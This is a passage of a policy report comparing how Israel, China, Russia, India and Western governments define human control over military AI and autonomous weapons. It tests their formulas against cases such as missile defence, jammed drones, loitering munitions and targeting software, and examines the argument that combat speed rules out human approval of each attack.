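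Israel's 2025 submission to the United Nations lists operating military AI "within a responsible chain of human command and control" among the principles that states commonly share. It also recommends legal reviews and oversight by senior officials for uses with serious consequences. These points come from the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, a legally non-binding document that Israel had recently endorsed. The submission does not mention the Intelligence Directorate's procedure or require a person to approve each attack.

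| Text | What it says about the human role | Standing | Full text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDF data and AI strategy, 2022 | "we always have a person supervising" (an official's remark) | Strategy | Unclassified version exists but is not readily available |
| Intelligence Directorate procedure, date not given | A trained analyst identifies the target and an authorised officer approves it (IDF's description) | Binds intelligence officers | No |
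| IDF statement, June 2024, updated October 2026 | "operational commanders are those who approve strikes" | Public explanation | Yes |
| Submission to the UN, 2025 | "a responsible chain of human command and control" | Diplomatic position | Yes |

Israel's innovation ministry published an AI policy in December 2023, but its guidelines are voluntary and advise regulators on AI in their own fields. They give no instructions to officers choosing targets. *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023) reported that neither the IDF nor the defence ministry had disclosed a position on AI ethics or explainable AI. The 2024 statement has since provided part of this missing information for the two tools it covers.

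The Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023) credits Israel with keeping a human in the loop but argues that the tools need a formal legal review. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires such reviews, so the article bases this argument partly on the right to life under human rights law. In its statement, the IDF does not say whether Habsora or Lavender has had such a review.

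### Who is responsible for military AI

Dolinko and Antebi, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, found that no single Israeli body was responsible for defence AI as of May 2023. The defence ministry, the IDF, the civilian Innovation Authority, universities and companies each ran part of the field, which they called an "organized mess". This arrangement let Israel respond quickly to new threats, partly because soldiers, engineers and company founders often knew each other from military service. But no comprehensive document laid out the country's spending on defence AI, and some members of parliament could not see the classified budget. The researchers recommended a national plan with its own budget and oversight.

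The IDF's 2022 strategy did not meet that need, since an IDF plan cannot direct the other ministries and companies involved. Later reforms have concentrated more of the work within the armed forces. The C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, which runs the IDF's communications and computing, is now responsible for its AI systems. It contains an Information and Artificial Intelligence Division. Fabian's *Zamir says IDF to open new ‘unmanned systems and AI’ branch* (2026) dates this division to 2025, but Dolinko and Antebi described a division of that name as "newly established" in 2023. The 2025 division may be a larger version of the older one. It brought together projects from several computing units and added a unit made up largely of reservists from the technology industry, according to Egozi's *New AI Division In IDF*.

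Dagan, who presented the strategy in 2022, now heads the whole directorate. In May 2026 he attended the opening of Alumot, a unit that builds AI tools for troops at the front, according to Israel National News' *IDF launches new technological unit*. The defence ministry has its own AI and autonomy office, and its research directorate runs a defence AI research institute with the IDF's AI division. A new multi-year plan, Hoshen, covers integrating AI across the forces.

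In September 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, announced an Unmanned Systems and AI Branch that would stand alongside the ground forces, air force and navy, and promised to open it by early December. *Israeli military establishing new unmanned systems and AI arm* (Amiton, 2026) reports that the IDF was still setting it up on 2 December. The branch will have one division for robotics and another for AI.

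Zamir said in September that its uncrewed systems would work alongside soldiers "or in independent missions", but gave no further details. The Intelligence Directorate's procedure is poorly suited to such missions because it governs how analysts identify targets from intelligence. When a robot meets an armed man in a tunnel, there is no time to send his details to a target room. The robot may need an operator's permission to fire, but the IDF's statement on Habsora and Lavender does not address this.

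Commanders are also under pressure to use the new tools. Israel National News' *Israel's military goes high-tech* reports that Zamir warned senior officers at a forum in November that those who failed to make full use of technology would not accomplish their missions. This warning gives officers a stronger reason to use the software than to question it. According to the outlet's Hebrew edition, the IDF said at the forum that AI helps it identify and classify targets and shortens the time it takes to plan and carry out strikes.

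### Relying on the procedure for every target

Supporters of the Israeli approach can argue that the IDF needs no separate rule on AI because it already regulates the most important decision, the approval of a target. An attack on the wrong building is unlawful whether a program or an analyst made the first mistake. A procedure that applies to every target also avoids disputes over definitions. An analyst has the same duties whether Lavender is a database, as the IDF calls it, or an AI system, as others call it. The IDF also does not have to rewrite the procedure each time engineers replace the software.

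This case is stronger because the person who identifies a target does not decide whether to attack it. An analyst who is too keen to find targets still has to convince an intelligence officer, lawyers and a commander. Mimran and Dahan add that, according to the IDF, Habsora presents the information behind its recommendations in an understandable form, so analysts can examine the evidence themselves. If all these people do their jobs, a bad suggestion should rarely lead to a strike.

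Several checks give much less protection if they all depend on the same evidence. A lawyer who reads in a summary that the workshop stores rockets will normally advise on that basis. Mimran and Dahan accept that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, even when commanders are free to reject a recommendation. The number of targets makes careful checking harder. A former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that the IDF had 400 new targets on some days and struck half of them the same day, compared with 50 to 100 new targets a year around 2009. Many teams can work at once, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target, but a procedure that worked in 2009 may need far more analysts and lawyers to work as well today.

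Outsiders cannot tell whether the IDF has made that adjustment, because they cannot read the procedure. The IDF's summary does not disclose how many sources an analyst needs, how certain the analyst must be, what rank the approving officer holds or who may grant exceptions. According to the summary, the IDF updates the procedure "as needed", so it could drop a requirement without public notice. Mimran and Dahan want the separate approval and the review in the target room to apply "always", "without exceptions", but outsiders cannot confirm that they do. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders in Gaza, and that claims about the AI systems cannot be fully verified without access to them.

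Secrecy also makes it hard to judge allegations that staff broke the rules. A former intelligence officer told the newspaper Haaretz that reservists working in the Targeting Directorate had looked for targets despite having no intelligence background, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. The IDF says only trained and authorised analysts may identify targets. The reservists could have broken the procedure, received a quick authorisation under it, or only gathered material for qualified analysts. An outsider would need the text of the procedure and records of who approved what to know which of these happened.

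The IDF has a legitimate reason to keep some of this secret. If Hamas knew exactly which signs lead an analyst to classify a building as a weapons store, it could avoid them or fake them at a school. Commanders, military lawyers and investigators can also enforce an unpublished rule, because they can read it. But Israel could keep the intelligence criteria classified and still publish who must approve a target, who can waive a step and how often reviewers reject a proposal. The Pentagon publishes its approval procedure for autonomous weapons, including the waiver, and Britain publishes most of its directive on military AI.

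## China, Russia and India: broad principles, few published rules

China, Russia and India have each told other governments that people should keep control over military AI, but none is known to have published an order telling its own forces how to do so. Israel, by comparison, has described the procedure its officers follow. Most of the evidence on China, Russia and India comes from papers written for United Nations meetings, in which diplomats explain what international rules their governments would accept. These papers are weaker evidence of military practice than a directive would be, because officers are not required to follow them.

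China has offered to ban a very small class of autonomous weapons. Russia opposes any new ban and wants each state to decide what human control means. India has a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, but human control is not one of its principles.

### China's documents and their readers

China's State Council Information Office, which writes for the public at home and abroad, published a defence white paper in July 2019. The white paper lists AI among several technologies whose military use was accelerating, and states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese term, often translated as "intelligentised" warfare, refers to fighting in which AI does more of the work of finding the enemy, planning and attacking. The government also conceded that its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, which gave it a reason to adopt AI quickly. The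 white paper contains no rule on who may approve an attack.

China wrote its later papers for diplomats. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the paper, China asked governments, above all the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. According to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications*, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted another paper in November 2022, in which China asked governments to prioritize ethics and warned that misuse of AI could undermine human dignity.

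The most detailed proposal, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022), came between these two. It divides autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

### Five conditions for an unacceptable weapon

| Condition | China's wording | A weapon that escapes it |
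|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | A drone that only jams radios |
| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | A drone whose operator approves the final attack |
| Impossibility of termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | A munition that its operator can call off by radio |
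| Indiscriminate killing | kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radar emitters |
| Evolution | learns by itself and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | Any weapon with fixed software |

A weapon that lacks any one of the five characteristics falls outside the ban. *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, published by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, also interprets the ban as requiring all five. China writes that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these, which leaves room to add more. But if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth would narrow the ban rather than widen it.

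Among weapons already in use, the anti-personnel landmine probably comes closest to meeting China's definition. It kills, nobody controls it once it is buried, most models cannot be switched off, and it harms civilians and soldiers alike. The ban would still not cover it, because it cannot learn. China surely did not write the definition with landmines in mind, but a ban that excludes a weapon this indiscriminate and uncontrollable will cover few others.

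The systems that worry campaigners fall outside the ban more easily. The ban would not cover a Phalanx gun, because its crew can switch it off. Even if the Kargu-2 did attack targets in Libya without a data link, the ban would cover it only if it also attacked regardless of the target and developed unexpected abilities through learning. The circling munition from the earlier sections would be excluded because it attacks only one type of target and its software is fixed.

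"Evolution" would be the hardest condition for an inspector to apply, because the result depends on what people expected of the weapon. A manufacturer could escape the ban by predicting that its drone would learn to recognise new kinds of vehicle. China accepts that the wording needs work and encourages more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution. The French ethics committee's test is easier to apply, because it measures changes in the weapon against the framework the commander has set.

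The condition on indiscriminate killing further reduces what the ban would add, because the rule of distinction already makes it unlawful to use a weapon that kills regardless of target. A treaty could still discourage governments from acquiring one. China has suggested modelling the ban on the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits their use and transfer but not their development. Human Rights Watch (2021) listed China, with the qualification "on use only", among 40 countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons.

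The proposal has been consistent. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* traces the five features to 2018 and calls the definition "somewhat narrow", which understates how narrow it is.

### Weapons that are neither acceptable nor unacceptable

China's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Their use must also comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

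The circling munition does not meet the standard for an acceptable weapon once it flies out of radio range, because nobody can then suspend its operation. But it also lacks two of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. China wants to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, and gives no rule for a munition in neither group. Many of the weapons that armies are now buying could also fall outside both groups, since enemy jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

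China would have one of the tighter policies in this comparison if it held its own forces to the standard for acceptable weapons, which would require them to keep a working link to every autonomous weapon they launched. But the paper leaves the "specific measures and implementation mechanism" to each country. It recommends restraint in research, interaction between people and machines throughout a weapon's life, and systematic training for the staff who develop and use the weapon. China has not published an instruction that requires its officers or engineers to do any of this.

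China's more recent *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, adds little. It deals largely with the CCW in general and with landmine clearance. Its one paragraph on military AI calls for a "people centered" approach, respect for humanitarian law and efforts to minimise collateral casualties, but mentions neither the five conditions nor human control over weapons. China probably has not abandoned them, since it refers readers to its earlier position papers, but it did not use the opportunity to repeat them a year before the treaty's 2026 review conference.

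### Russia: control in whatever form the state chooses

In 2022 Russia adopted an internal concept for its armed forces' development and use of weapons with AI. That October, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) cited the adoption as evidence of the importance Russia attached to autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, describes the concept as internal guidelines for human accountability in AI-enabled platforms.

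Russia's concept is addressed to the armed forces, so it would be better evidence than anything written for diplomats, but public descriptions of it are too general to show what an officer must do. It is also unclear how much of it Russia has released. The concept is not on the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) published list of papers submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022. *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes on the website Knowt, calls it non-public, but unsigned notes on someone else's paper are weak evidence.

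Russia's diplomatic papers are much more detailed, and their main ideas are older than the concept. Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) already committed the country to human control over autonomous weapons, however advanced they might be, while leaving the form of control to each state. In its 2025 contribution to a UN report on military AI, Russia calls human control "an important constraint" and lists eight ways to exercise it:

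- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults;
- limiting the types of target;
- limiting how long, where and on what scale the system operates;
- intervening in time and switching it off;
- testing it in real operating conditions;
- letting only trained people operate it;
- controlling the production of its parts and of the finished product;
- controlling how it is sorted and disposed of at the end of its life.

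Some of these methods, such as limits on target, place and time, give an officer some control over what the circling munition will hit. Factory inspections and proper disposal are sensible, but they have nothing to do with whether anyone has checked the area for civilians. Russia does not say which methods a weapon needs or how many, so a government could claim human control on the basis of good manufacturing.

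Russia comes closest to a firm requirement in its 2025 statement that the control system should let "a human operator or the upper-level control system" change how a weapon operates, including by deactivating it. A computer that manages a swarm of drones might count as the upper-level system. If so, the "or" in this unofficial English translation would mean that no person needs to be able to stop the attack.

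Russia's latest paper, from June 2026, is looser still, listing "timely intervention and deactivation" as only one of several possible methods of control (Russia, 2026). It refers to the 2025 contribution for its principles, so the looser wording may be an abridgement rather than a change of policy.

This approach gives the commander wide discretion. According to Russia's 2025 contribution, the official who gives the system its mission and orders its use is responsible. That official must understand how the system works, decide whether using it makes sense and plan how to use it. This identifies the responsible person more precisely than Japan's reference to "ultimate command". But the official decides on the information available at the time, and Russia sets no minimum for that information. Unlike the American directive, the Russian paper also does not specify which weapons need a more senior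 official's approval.

In 2024 Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous uncrewed device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any involvement of the operator. This definition excludes many weapons from the discussion. A circling munition, for example, is ordnance because it destroys itself along with its target. An uncrewed aircraft that dropped bombs and flew home might qualify, but only if the operator had no involvement.

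Software that proposes targets gets even less scrutiny. Russia's 2025 list of ways to reduce risk includes giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions. Russia evidently considers this safer than using AI in weapons that act by themselves. That is reasonable as long as officers check the results, but none of the Russian papers discusses automation bias. Russian forces already have such tools. Grantland and colleagues describe Glaz, which extracts coordinates from drone video, and Groza, which calculates ranges and firing data, as part of an effort to speed up commanders' decisions.

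### India: trustworthy AI without a principle on human control

India's main published framework, the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework and Guidelines, comes from its defence establishment and is meant for the armed forces. General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, head of the state's Defence Research and Development Organisation, launched it on 17 October 2024, according to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024). Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare* credits the Scientific Analysis Group with developing the framework and reports that Chauhan said it was essential for AI systems to work as intended and withstand attacks by adversaries.

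India's framework has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The list does not include human control or any close equivalent of the American and NATO principles of responsibility and governability. An evaluator might look for an off switch under "safety and security", but that principle does not require one.

India's five principles concern the quality of an AI system and do not address who decides on an attack. A drone could satisfy all five if it reliably told tanks from buses, resisted hacking, recorded the reasons for each choice, performed equally well in every region and stored no personal data. It could still attack without human approval.

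*AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, India's 2025 submission to the UN, calls human judgement and oversight "essential to mitigate risks and ensure compliance with international humanitarian law." It does not specify who must exercise judgement or at what stage, and it presents the ETAI principles three paragraphs later without connecting them to this statement. The submission describes ETAI as a framework that India "is developing", several months after its launch, so the contents may still be changing.

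India's defence ministry has set up two bodies that could write firmer instructions. The Defence AI Council gives strategic guidance, and the Defence AI Project Agency helps the services adopt AI. Gowri (2026) argues in a paper for CAPSS, an Indian defence think tank, that the country still needs comprehensive regulation to support the use of AI in military operations.

| Text | Intended for | What it says about the human role | Standing |
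|---|---|---|---|
| China, working paper, August 2022 | Other governments | Acceptable weapons are "always under human control" | Proposal |
| China, working paper, November 2025 | Other governments | Nothing on human control of weapons | Diplomatic position |
| Russia, concept, 2022 | Russian armed forces | Human accountability (Lieber Institute's description) | Internal guidelines |
| Russia, UN contribution, 2025 | Other governments | Control is "an important constraint"; its form is up to each state | Diplomatic position |
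| India, ETAI framework, October 2024 | Indian armed forces | Not among the five principles | Framework and guidelines |
| India, UN submission, 2025 | Other governments | "Human judgement and oversight" is "essential" | Diplomatic position |

### Why they resist a detailed common standard

Russia argues that existing law is enough. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon and bind people rather than machines. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market breaks the law, just as one who shells the market does. Russia adds that automation can reduce errors by tired or frightened operators. India also holds that humanitarian law applies fully to military AI and that AI may make the law easier to follow, though it supports "appropriate" regulation of military use. China relies less on the argument that existing law is enough, since it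 has proposed a new ban.

This reasoning works well for the market, where the violation is obvious, but gives a commander less help with the circling munition. The rule on precautions does not state how old a surveillance picture may be when the munition takes off, or whether the munition needs a radio link. Armies usually answer such questions in directives and manuals, which China, Russia and India have largely not published.

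China and Russia also want to settle definitions before negotiating restrictions. This is reasonable, since France and the United States use "autonomous" differently. But Russia considers it premature even to discuss restrictions until states have agreed on a common vocabulary by consensus. Any one state can block consensus, so Russia could postpone that discussion indefinitely. It also insists that a definition must not describe weapons "through functions only", which rules out the purely functional American one.

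All three governments worry that rules would favour countries that already lead in AI. China says that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. India warns against stigmatising the technology and opposes restrictions on access to it for development. Russia goes furthest and claims that Western standards for "responsible" AI would give their sponsors complete freedom of action while holding back "undesirable" countries. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* reports that President Putin has tied leadership in AI to Russia's sovereignty and security, and that sanctions have hurt the country's technology industry. Russia therefore has an obvious interest in opposing standards that it did not help to write.

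The suspicion has some basis, because the United States and its allies drafted many of the phrases now in use. In 2024 Russia rejected "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement", saying they had no general relation to law. A year later it added "context-appropriate human control and judgement" to the list, along with predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Yet reliability comes first in Russia's own list of control methods. Russia evidently objects less to the qualities themselves than to other countries using these words to judge its weapons. In a separate statement, Russia criticised the declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying it tried to settle the debate in advance.

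### How far the papers restrain their own governments

There are reasons to take the statements seriously. China and Russia have repeated their main positions for years, and both have named features that designers could build into a weapon, such as a means of stopping an attack. Their generals, like those elsewhere, also have self-interested reasons to want weapons they can control. Unpublished rules may also exist. Russia says that its administrative documents and training programmes for all military personnel cover humanitarian law, including how it applies to new weapons.

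China, Russia and India each reserve the right to decide how much human control is enough, so any of them could loosen its practice without contradicting its published papers. Russia wants any exchange of information to remain voluntary and opposes "arbitrary" international oversight. None of the papers creates a way for outsiders to check a weapon or for a soldier to report a breach.

Human control also does not guarantee lawful conduct. The Lieber Institute article notes that Russian operators in Ukraine have deliberately attacked civilians with drones they were steering in real time.

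Grantland and colleagues report that Chinese military engineers are training AI to coordinate dozens of flying drones and ground robots in a single attack, and that the state-owned manufacturer Norinco presented an autonomous combat vehicle in early 2025. Neither project contradicts China's position. A swarm could be acceptable under the 2022 paper if an officer can suspend all of it at any time, and it would almost certainly fall outside the ban even if nobody could suspend it. To judge whether an officer could always do so, outsiders would need to know how the swarm behaves when the enemy jams its radio, and China has not published that. In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at an international summit on the technology's responsible use.

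Bode et al. (2023), who compare China, Russia and the United States, argue that without global rules, what armed forces do with autonomous weapons will shape the norms of warfare and the quality of human control. On that view, what China has its drones do after losing contact will matter more than how it defines an unacceptable weapon. India could make its position firmer more easily than China or Russia, because it already has a framework for its own forces and has told the UN that human judgement is essential. It would only need to add that requirement to the framework and say which officer must exercise the judgement.

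## Does a person have to approve each attack?

Most governments that have published a position do not require a person to approve each attack. Israel comes closest. Under its procedure, an operational commander approves every strike, but its public account is about targets that intelligence analysts identify. The other governments either allow the human decision to be made earlier, when an officer launches a weapon or sets its limits, or do not specify when it must be made. In the table, quotation marks show exact wording, sometimes in translation, and the other entries are paraphrases.

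| Government | Year | Wording on the human role | What it covers | Approval of each attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2012, reissued 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Weapons only | Not required |
| Canada | 2017 | "appropriate human involvement" | Capabilities that can exert lethal force | Not required |
| France | 2019 | No life-and-death decisions by a machine operating fully autonomously and beyond any human control | Lethal weapons | Not required |
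| NATO | 2021 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | All military AI, including decision support | Not required |
| Germany | 2021 | Rejects lethal autonomous weapons completely removed from human control | Lethal weapons | Not required |
| Britain | 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets" | Weapons; a 2024 directive adds decision support | Not required |
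| China | 2022 | Acceptable weapons are "always under human control" | Weapons only | Not stated |
| Israel | 2024 | "operational commanders are those who approve strikes" | Targets that analysts identify, with or without software | Required, by the IDF's account |
| Japan | 2025 | Rejects a weapon that "operates completely without human involvement" | Research on lethal weapons | Not required |
| Russia | 2025 | Human control is "an important constraint" | Military AI | Not required |
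| India | 2025 | "Human judgement and oversight" is "essential" | Military AI | Not stated |
| Australia | 2026 | "Proportionate controls" | All defence AI | Not required |
| Japan | 2026 | "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" | All defence AI, including decision support | Not required |

The American wording is deliberately vague, as US diplomats acknowledged in a 2016 statement at the United Nations, cited by Just Security. Officials sometimes describe a stricter practice than their rules require. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The statement describes the department's current practice, and officials can decide which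 decisions are "critical".

### What earlier surveys found

Earlier surveys of military AI strategies covered broader questions. Gray and Ertan reviewed the 30 countries then in NATO, using documents that were public as of January 2021. They found only two dedicated defence AI strategies and noted that members set different thresholds for true autonomy and differed in their willingness to deploy it. Their country profiles record each state's strategy and its equipment, from uncrewed vehicles to missile defences. The profiles were not designed to show who approves an attack, and most of the wording in the table is newer than the survey.

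Grantland and colleagues, a team of student researchers, studied six countries for the UN's disarmament research institute: the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India. They used government documents, think-tank reports and news coverage, and published preliminary conclusions in April 2026. In the French case, they warn that officers may rely too much on decision-support software, especially where a government has not clearly specified its standards for auditing, testing and oversight. This finding is more useful here than the survey's general picture of governments racing to adopt AI, because requiring a person to approve a strike means little without some standard for what that person checks.

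### Four weapons and systems under the national formulas

To make the formulas easier to compare, the table below applies them to a ship's automatic missile defence, a drone that loses its radio link after an operator has chosen its target, a loitering munition sent to find any vehicle of a given type, and software that proposes a hundred targets a day for human approval.

| Formula | Missile defence | Jammed drone | Loitering munition | Targeting software |
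|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permitted, usually without senior review | Permitted as semi-autonomous | Permitted after two senior reviews | Outside the directive |
| Britain | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if officials find the preset limits sufficient | Permitted; the project must state where people are involved |
| Australia and Canada | Permitted | Permitted | Left to officials | Permitted; no published standard for checking |
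| NATO | Permitted | Unclear once nobody can switch it off | Unclear beyond radio range | Permitted |
| France | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted within a commander's limits | Not covered by the rule on weapons |
| Germany | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted | No published answer |
| Japan | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on how reviewers regard the launch order | Permitted; a person must exercise judgement |
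| Israel | No published answer | Permitted if a commander approved the strike | No published answer | Permitted; analyst, intelligence officer and commander each decide |
| China | Acceptable if people can always suspend it | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable | Neither, beyond radio range | Not covered by the rule on weapons |
| Russia | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted; favoured as a way to reduce risk |
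| India | No published answer | No published answer | No published answer | Permitted with unspecified human oversight |

Missile defence causes the least disagreement. A ship's radar detects an object, a computer classifies it as a threat from its speed and course, and the gun fires unless a sailor intervenes. The crew has already chosen to switch on the automatic mode. Under the Department of Defense's definition, a supervised weapon must let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the sailor does not have to be able to stop the first shot. The exemption from senior review covers only "materiel" targets. The directive leaves the definition of that term to a separate military dictionary, so its own text does not settle whether an attacking aircraft with a pilot aboard counts.

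If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, a person has still approved the attack as long as the operator chose the target before the link failed. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target without a data connection, according to Just Security. In that case the software only steers, so even a strict rule of one approval per attack would allow it, unless the rule also required that someone be able to cancel the attack. An operator might need to cancel if, for example, a bus pulled up beside the target after the jamming started.

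The American directive has no specific rule for a lost link, though it lists jamming among the causes of failure that designers must plan for. A jammed drone cannot get input from an operator, so it must break off the attack if it strays outside the intended time and area. If it stays inside them, it may continue towards a target that now has a bus next to it. China's paper leaves the same gap for the drone as for a munition beyond radio range, because nobody can suspend the drone.

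A drone that loses its link before anyone has picked a target, and then picks one itself, is autonomous under the American definition. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia, came close to meeting this definition. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and use onboard cameras to identify and prioritise targets. If an operator selects a row of parked bombers and the drone decides which one to hit, the Pentagon could reasonably call the drone semi-autonomous. If the drone moves on to the next row because the first is already burning, it is much harder to argue that the operator chose the target.

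The countries' formulas for human oversight differ most on loitering munitions. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian weapon of roughly this kind, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming blocks radio control. Because the description comes from Russia's enemy, it does not prove how the weapon works. Just Security knows of no report that the US armed forces have fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has not said that it has none.

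Under the directive, the same munition can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how the crew uses it. Some homing munitions that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that make the seeker likely to detect only the targets an operator selected. A crew that has just spotted a launcher alone in a field can fire the munition at that field on this basis. Sending it to search a whole valley for launchers of the same model requires senior approval. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects to labels such as "human in the loop" because a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission.

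A rule that a person must approve "each attack" could still permit the searching munition, because a commander could say that the launch was the attack and that he approved it. To exclude the munition, the rule would have to require approval of each target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model trained on vehicles in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An operator who sees a picture of the proposed target might notice the mistake, but a commander who approves only the launch has no opportunity to do so.

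With the targeting software, a person approves every target, so the software satisfies the strictest reading of every formula that addresses it. Yet it could produce worse results than the searching munition. If one officer handles all hundred targets in a twelve-hour shift and does nothing else, each target gets about seven minutes. At 90 seconds each, the officer finishes in two and a half hours. Neither Britain nor Israel has published a minimum time per target or a maximum number of targets per officer. The American directive exempts such software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a test that would close this gap. They would require stricter oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work, carries the risks typical of machine learning, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, even when a person makes the final decision.

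### The argument from speed

The main argument against approval of each attack is that people are too slow. It has three steps:

1. In combat at machine speed, there is no time for a person to approve each attack.
2. Rivals will not wait for human approval, so a force that waits will lose.
3. Approval must therefore come earlier, before the fighting starts, or disappear.

The Pentagon makes a cautious version of this argument in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026. According to NDTV, the doctrine says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It predicts a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop).

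The claim that a person has too little time to approve each attack is true of missile defence. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying five metres above the water when it is about 28 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in less than 30 seconds. If six missiles arrive together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have under five seconds for each, even if the radar and the gun needed no time at all.

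Most planned strikes leave enough time for a person to approve each one. A weapons store that analysts have watched for three days will still be there after a ten-minute review. The staff may have other reasons to hurry, such as a long list of stores to attack before an offensive, but they can add reviewers or attack fewer stores.

Mobile targets fall between these two. If a rocket launcher drives away ten minutes after firing and a munition needs six minutes to reach it, four minutes remain to identify the launcher and approve the attack. If analysts take three minutes to identify it, the officer has one minute to decide, but if software identifies it in ten seconds, the officer has nearly four. AI can therefore give the officer more time to approve an attack, even though it supposedly makes approval impossible. But the Pentagon expects AI to reduce the time from detection to firing and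 "increase the tempo of operations", which suggests that much of the time saved will be used to attack sooner.

Jamming is a better reason than speed to let some drones choose targets, because an operator who receives no picture cannot approve a target, however much time is available. But this problem affects only weapons that lose contact, and engineers can reduce it by using better radios or fibre-optic cables, or by having the drone return when it has no approved target. It is not a reason to remove human approval at a headquarters with a working network.

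The claim about rivals is harder to check, because outsiders cannot inspect Chinese or Russian weapons. Judging by the V2U, Russia may already be letting weapons attack without approval where jamming is heavy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments unsure what such weapons can do may overestimate them, for fear of investing too little, and that rivals then respond in kind. Part of the danger could come from governments acting on the belief that everyone else has already stopped waiting for human approval.

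A force that keeps human approval will not necessarily lose to a rival that gives it up. The risk depends on the type of combat. When two drones fight over a trench, the one that fires first will often win, so a five-second pause for approval could lose the fight. In a bombing campaign, an enemy that skips review may strike sooner but waste its munitions on empty buildings and run out. In missile defence, the rival's approval policy hardly matters, because its missiles arrive just as fast whether a person or a machine chose to launch them.

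Moving approval earlier is quite different from dropping it, though the conclusion treats the two as similar. Hepworth and colleagues make the best case for moving it earlier. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", borrows from the way many Western armies already direct soldiers. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the method and the desired result, sets constraints and decides how much risk to accept. Subordinates then make local decisions. A captain can take a village without asking permission for every shot, and a commander might direct a group of robots in a similar way.

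The comparison between officers and machines is weakest when something unexpected happens. A captain who finds a school bus among the enemy trucks knows that the commander did not want it attacked, even though the order didn't mention buses. This way of commanding depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines satisfy several of its principles only in some contexts. A commander's advance decision also becomes a weaker substitute for approving each attack as the weapon searches for longer or in a busier area. An order to attack any fast boat that approaches a warship in the next five minutes may be as good as approval of each target, but a similar order for trucks near a town over the next six hours is a poor substitute.

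The argument from speed thus justifies automatic fire against incoming missiles and perhaps some fighting between machines, but not removing human approval for planned strikes. The American doctrine does not make this distinction clearly, though it warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It also says that relying exclusively on AI calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. Small Wars Journal (2026) said in June that the update of the American directive might relax its requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy. Such a change would be easier to defend than a general relaxation if the Pentagon defined "lower-risk" by the danger to people near the target.

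### The argument for approving each attack

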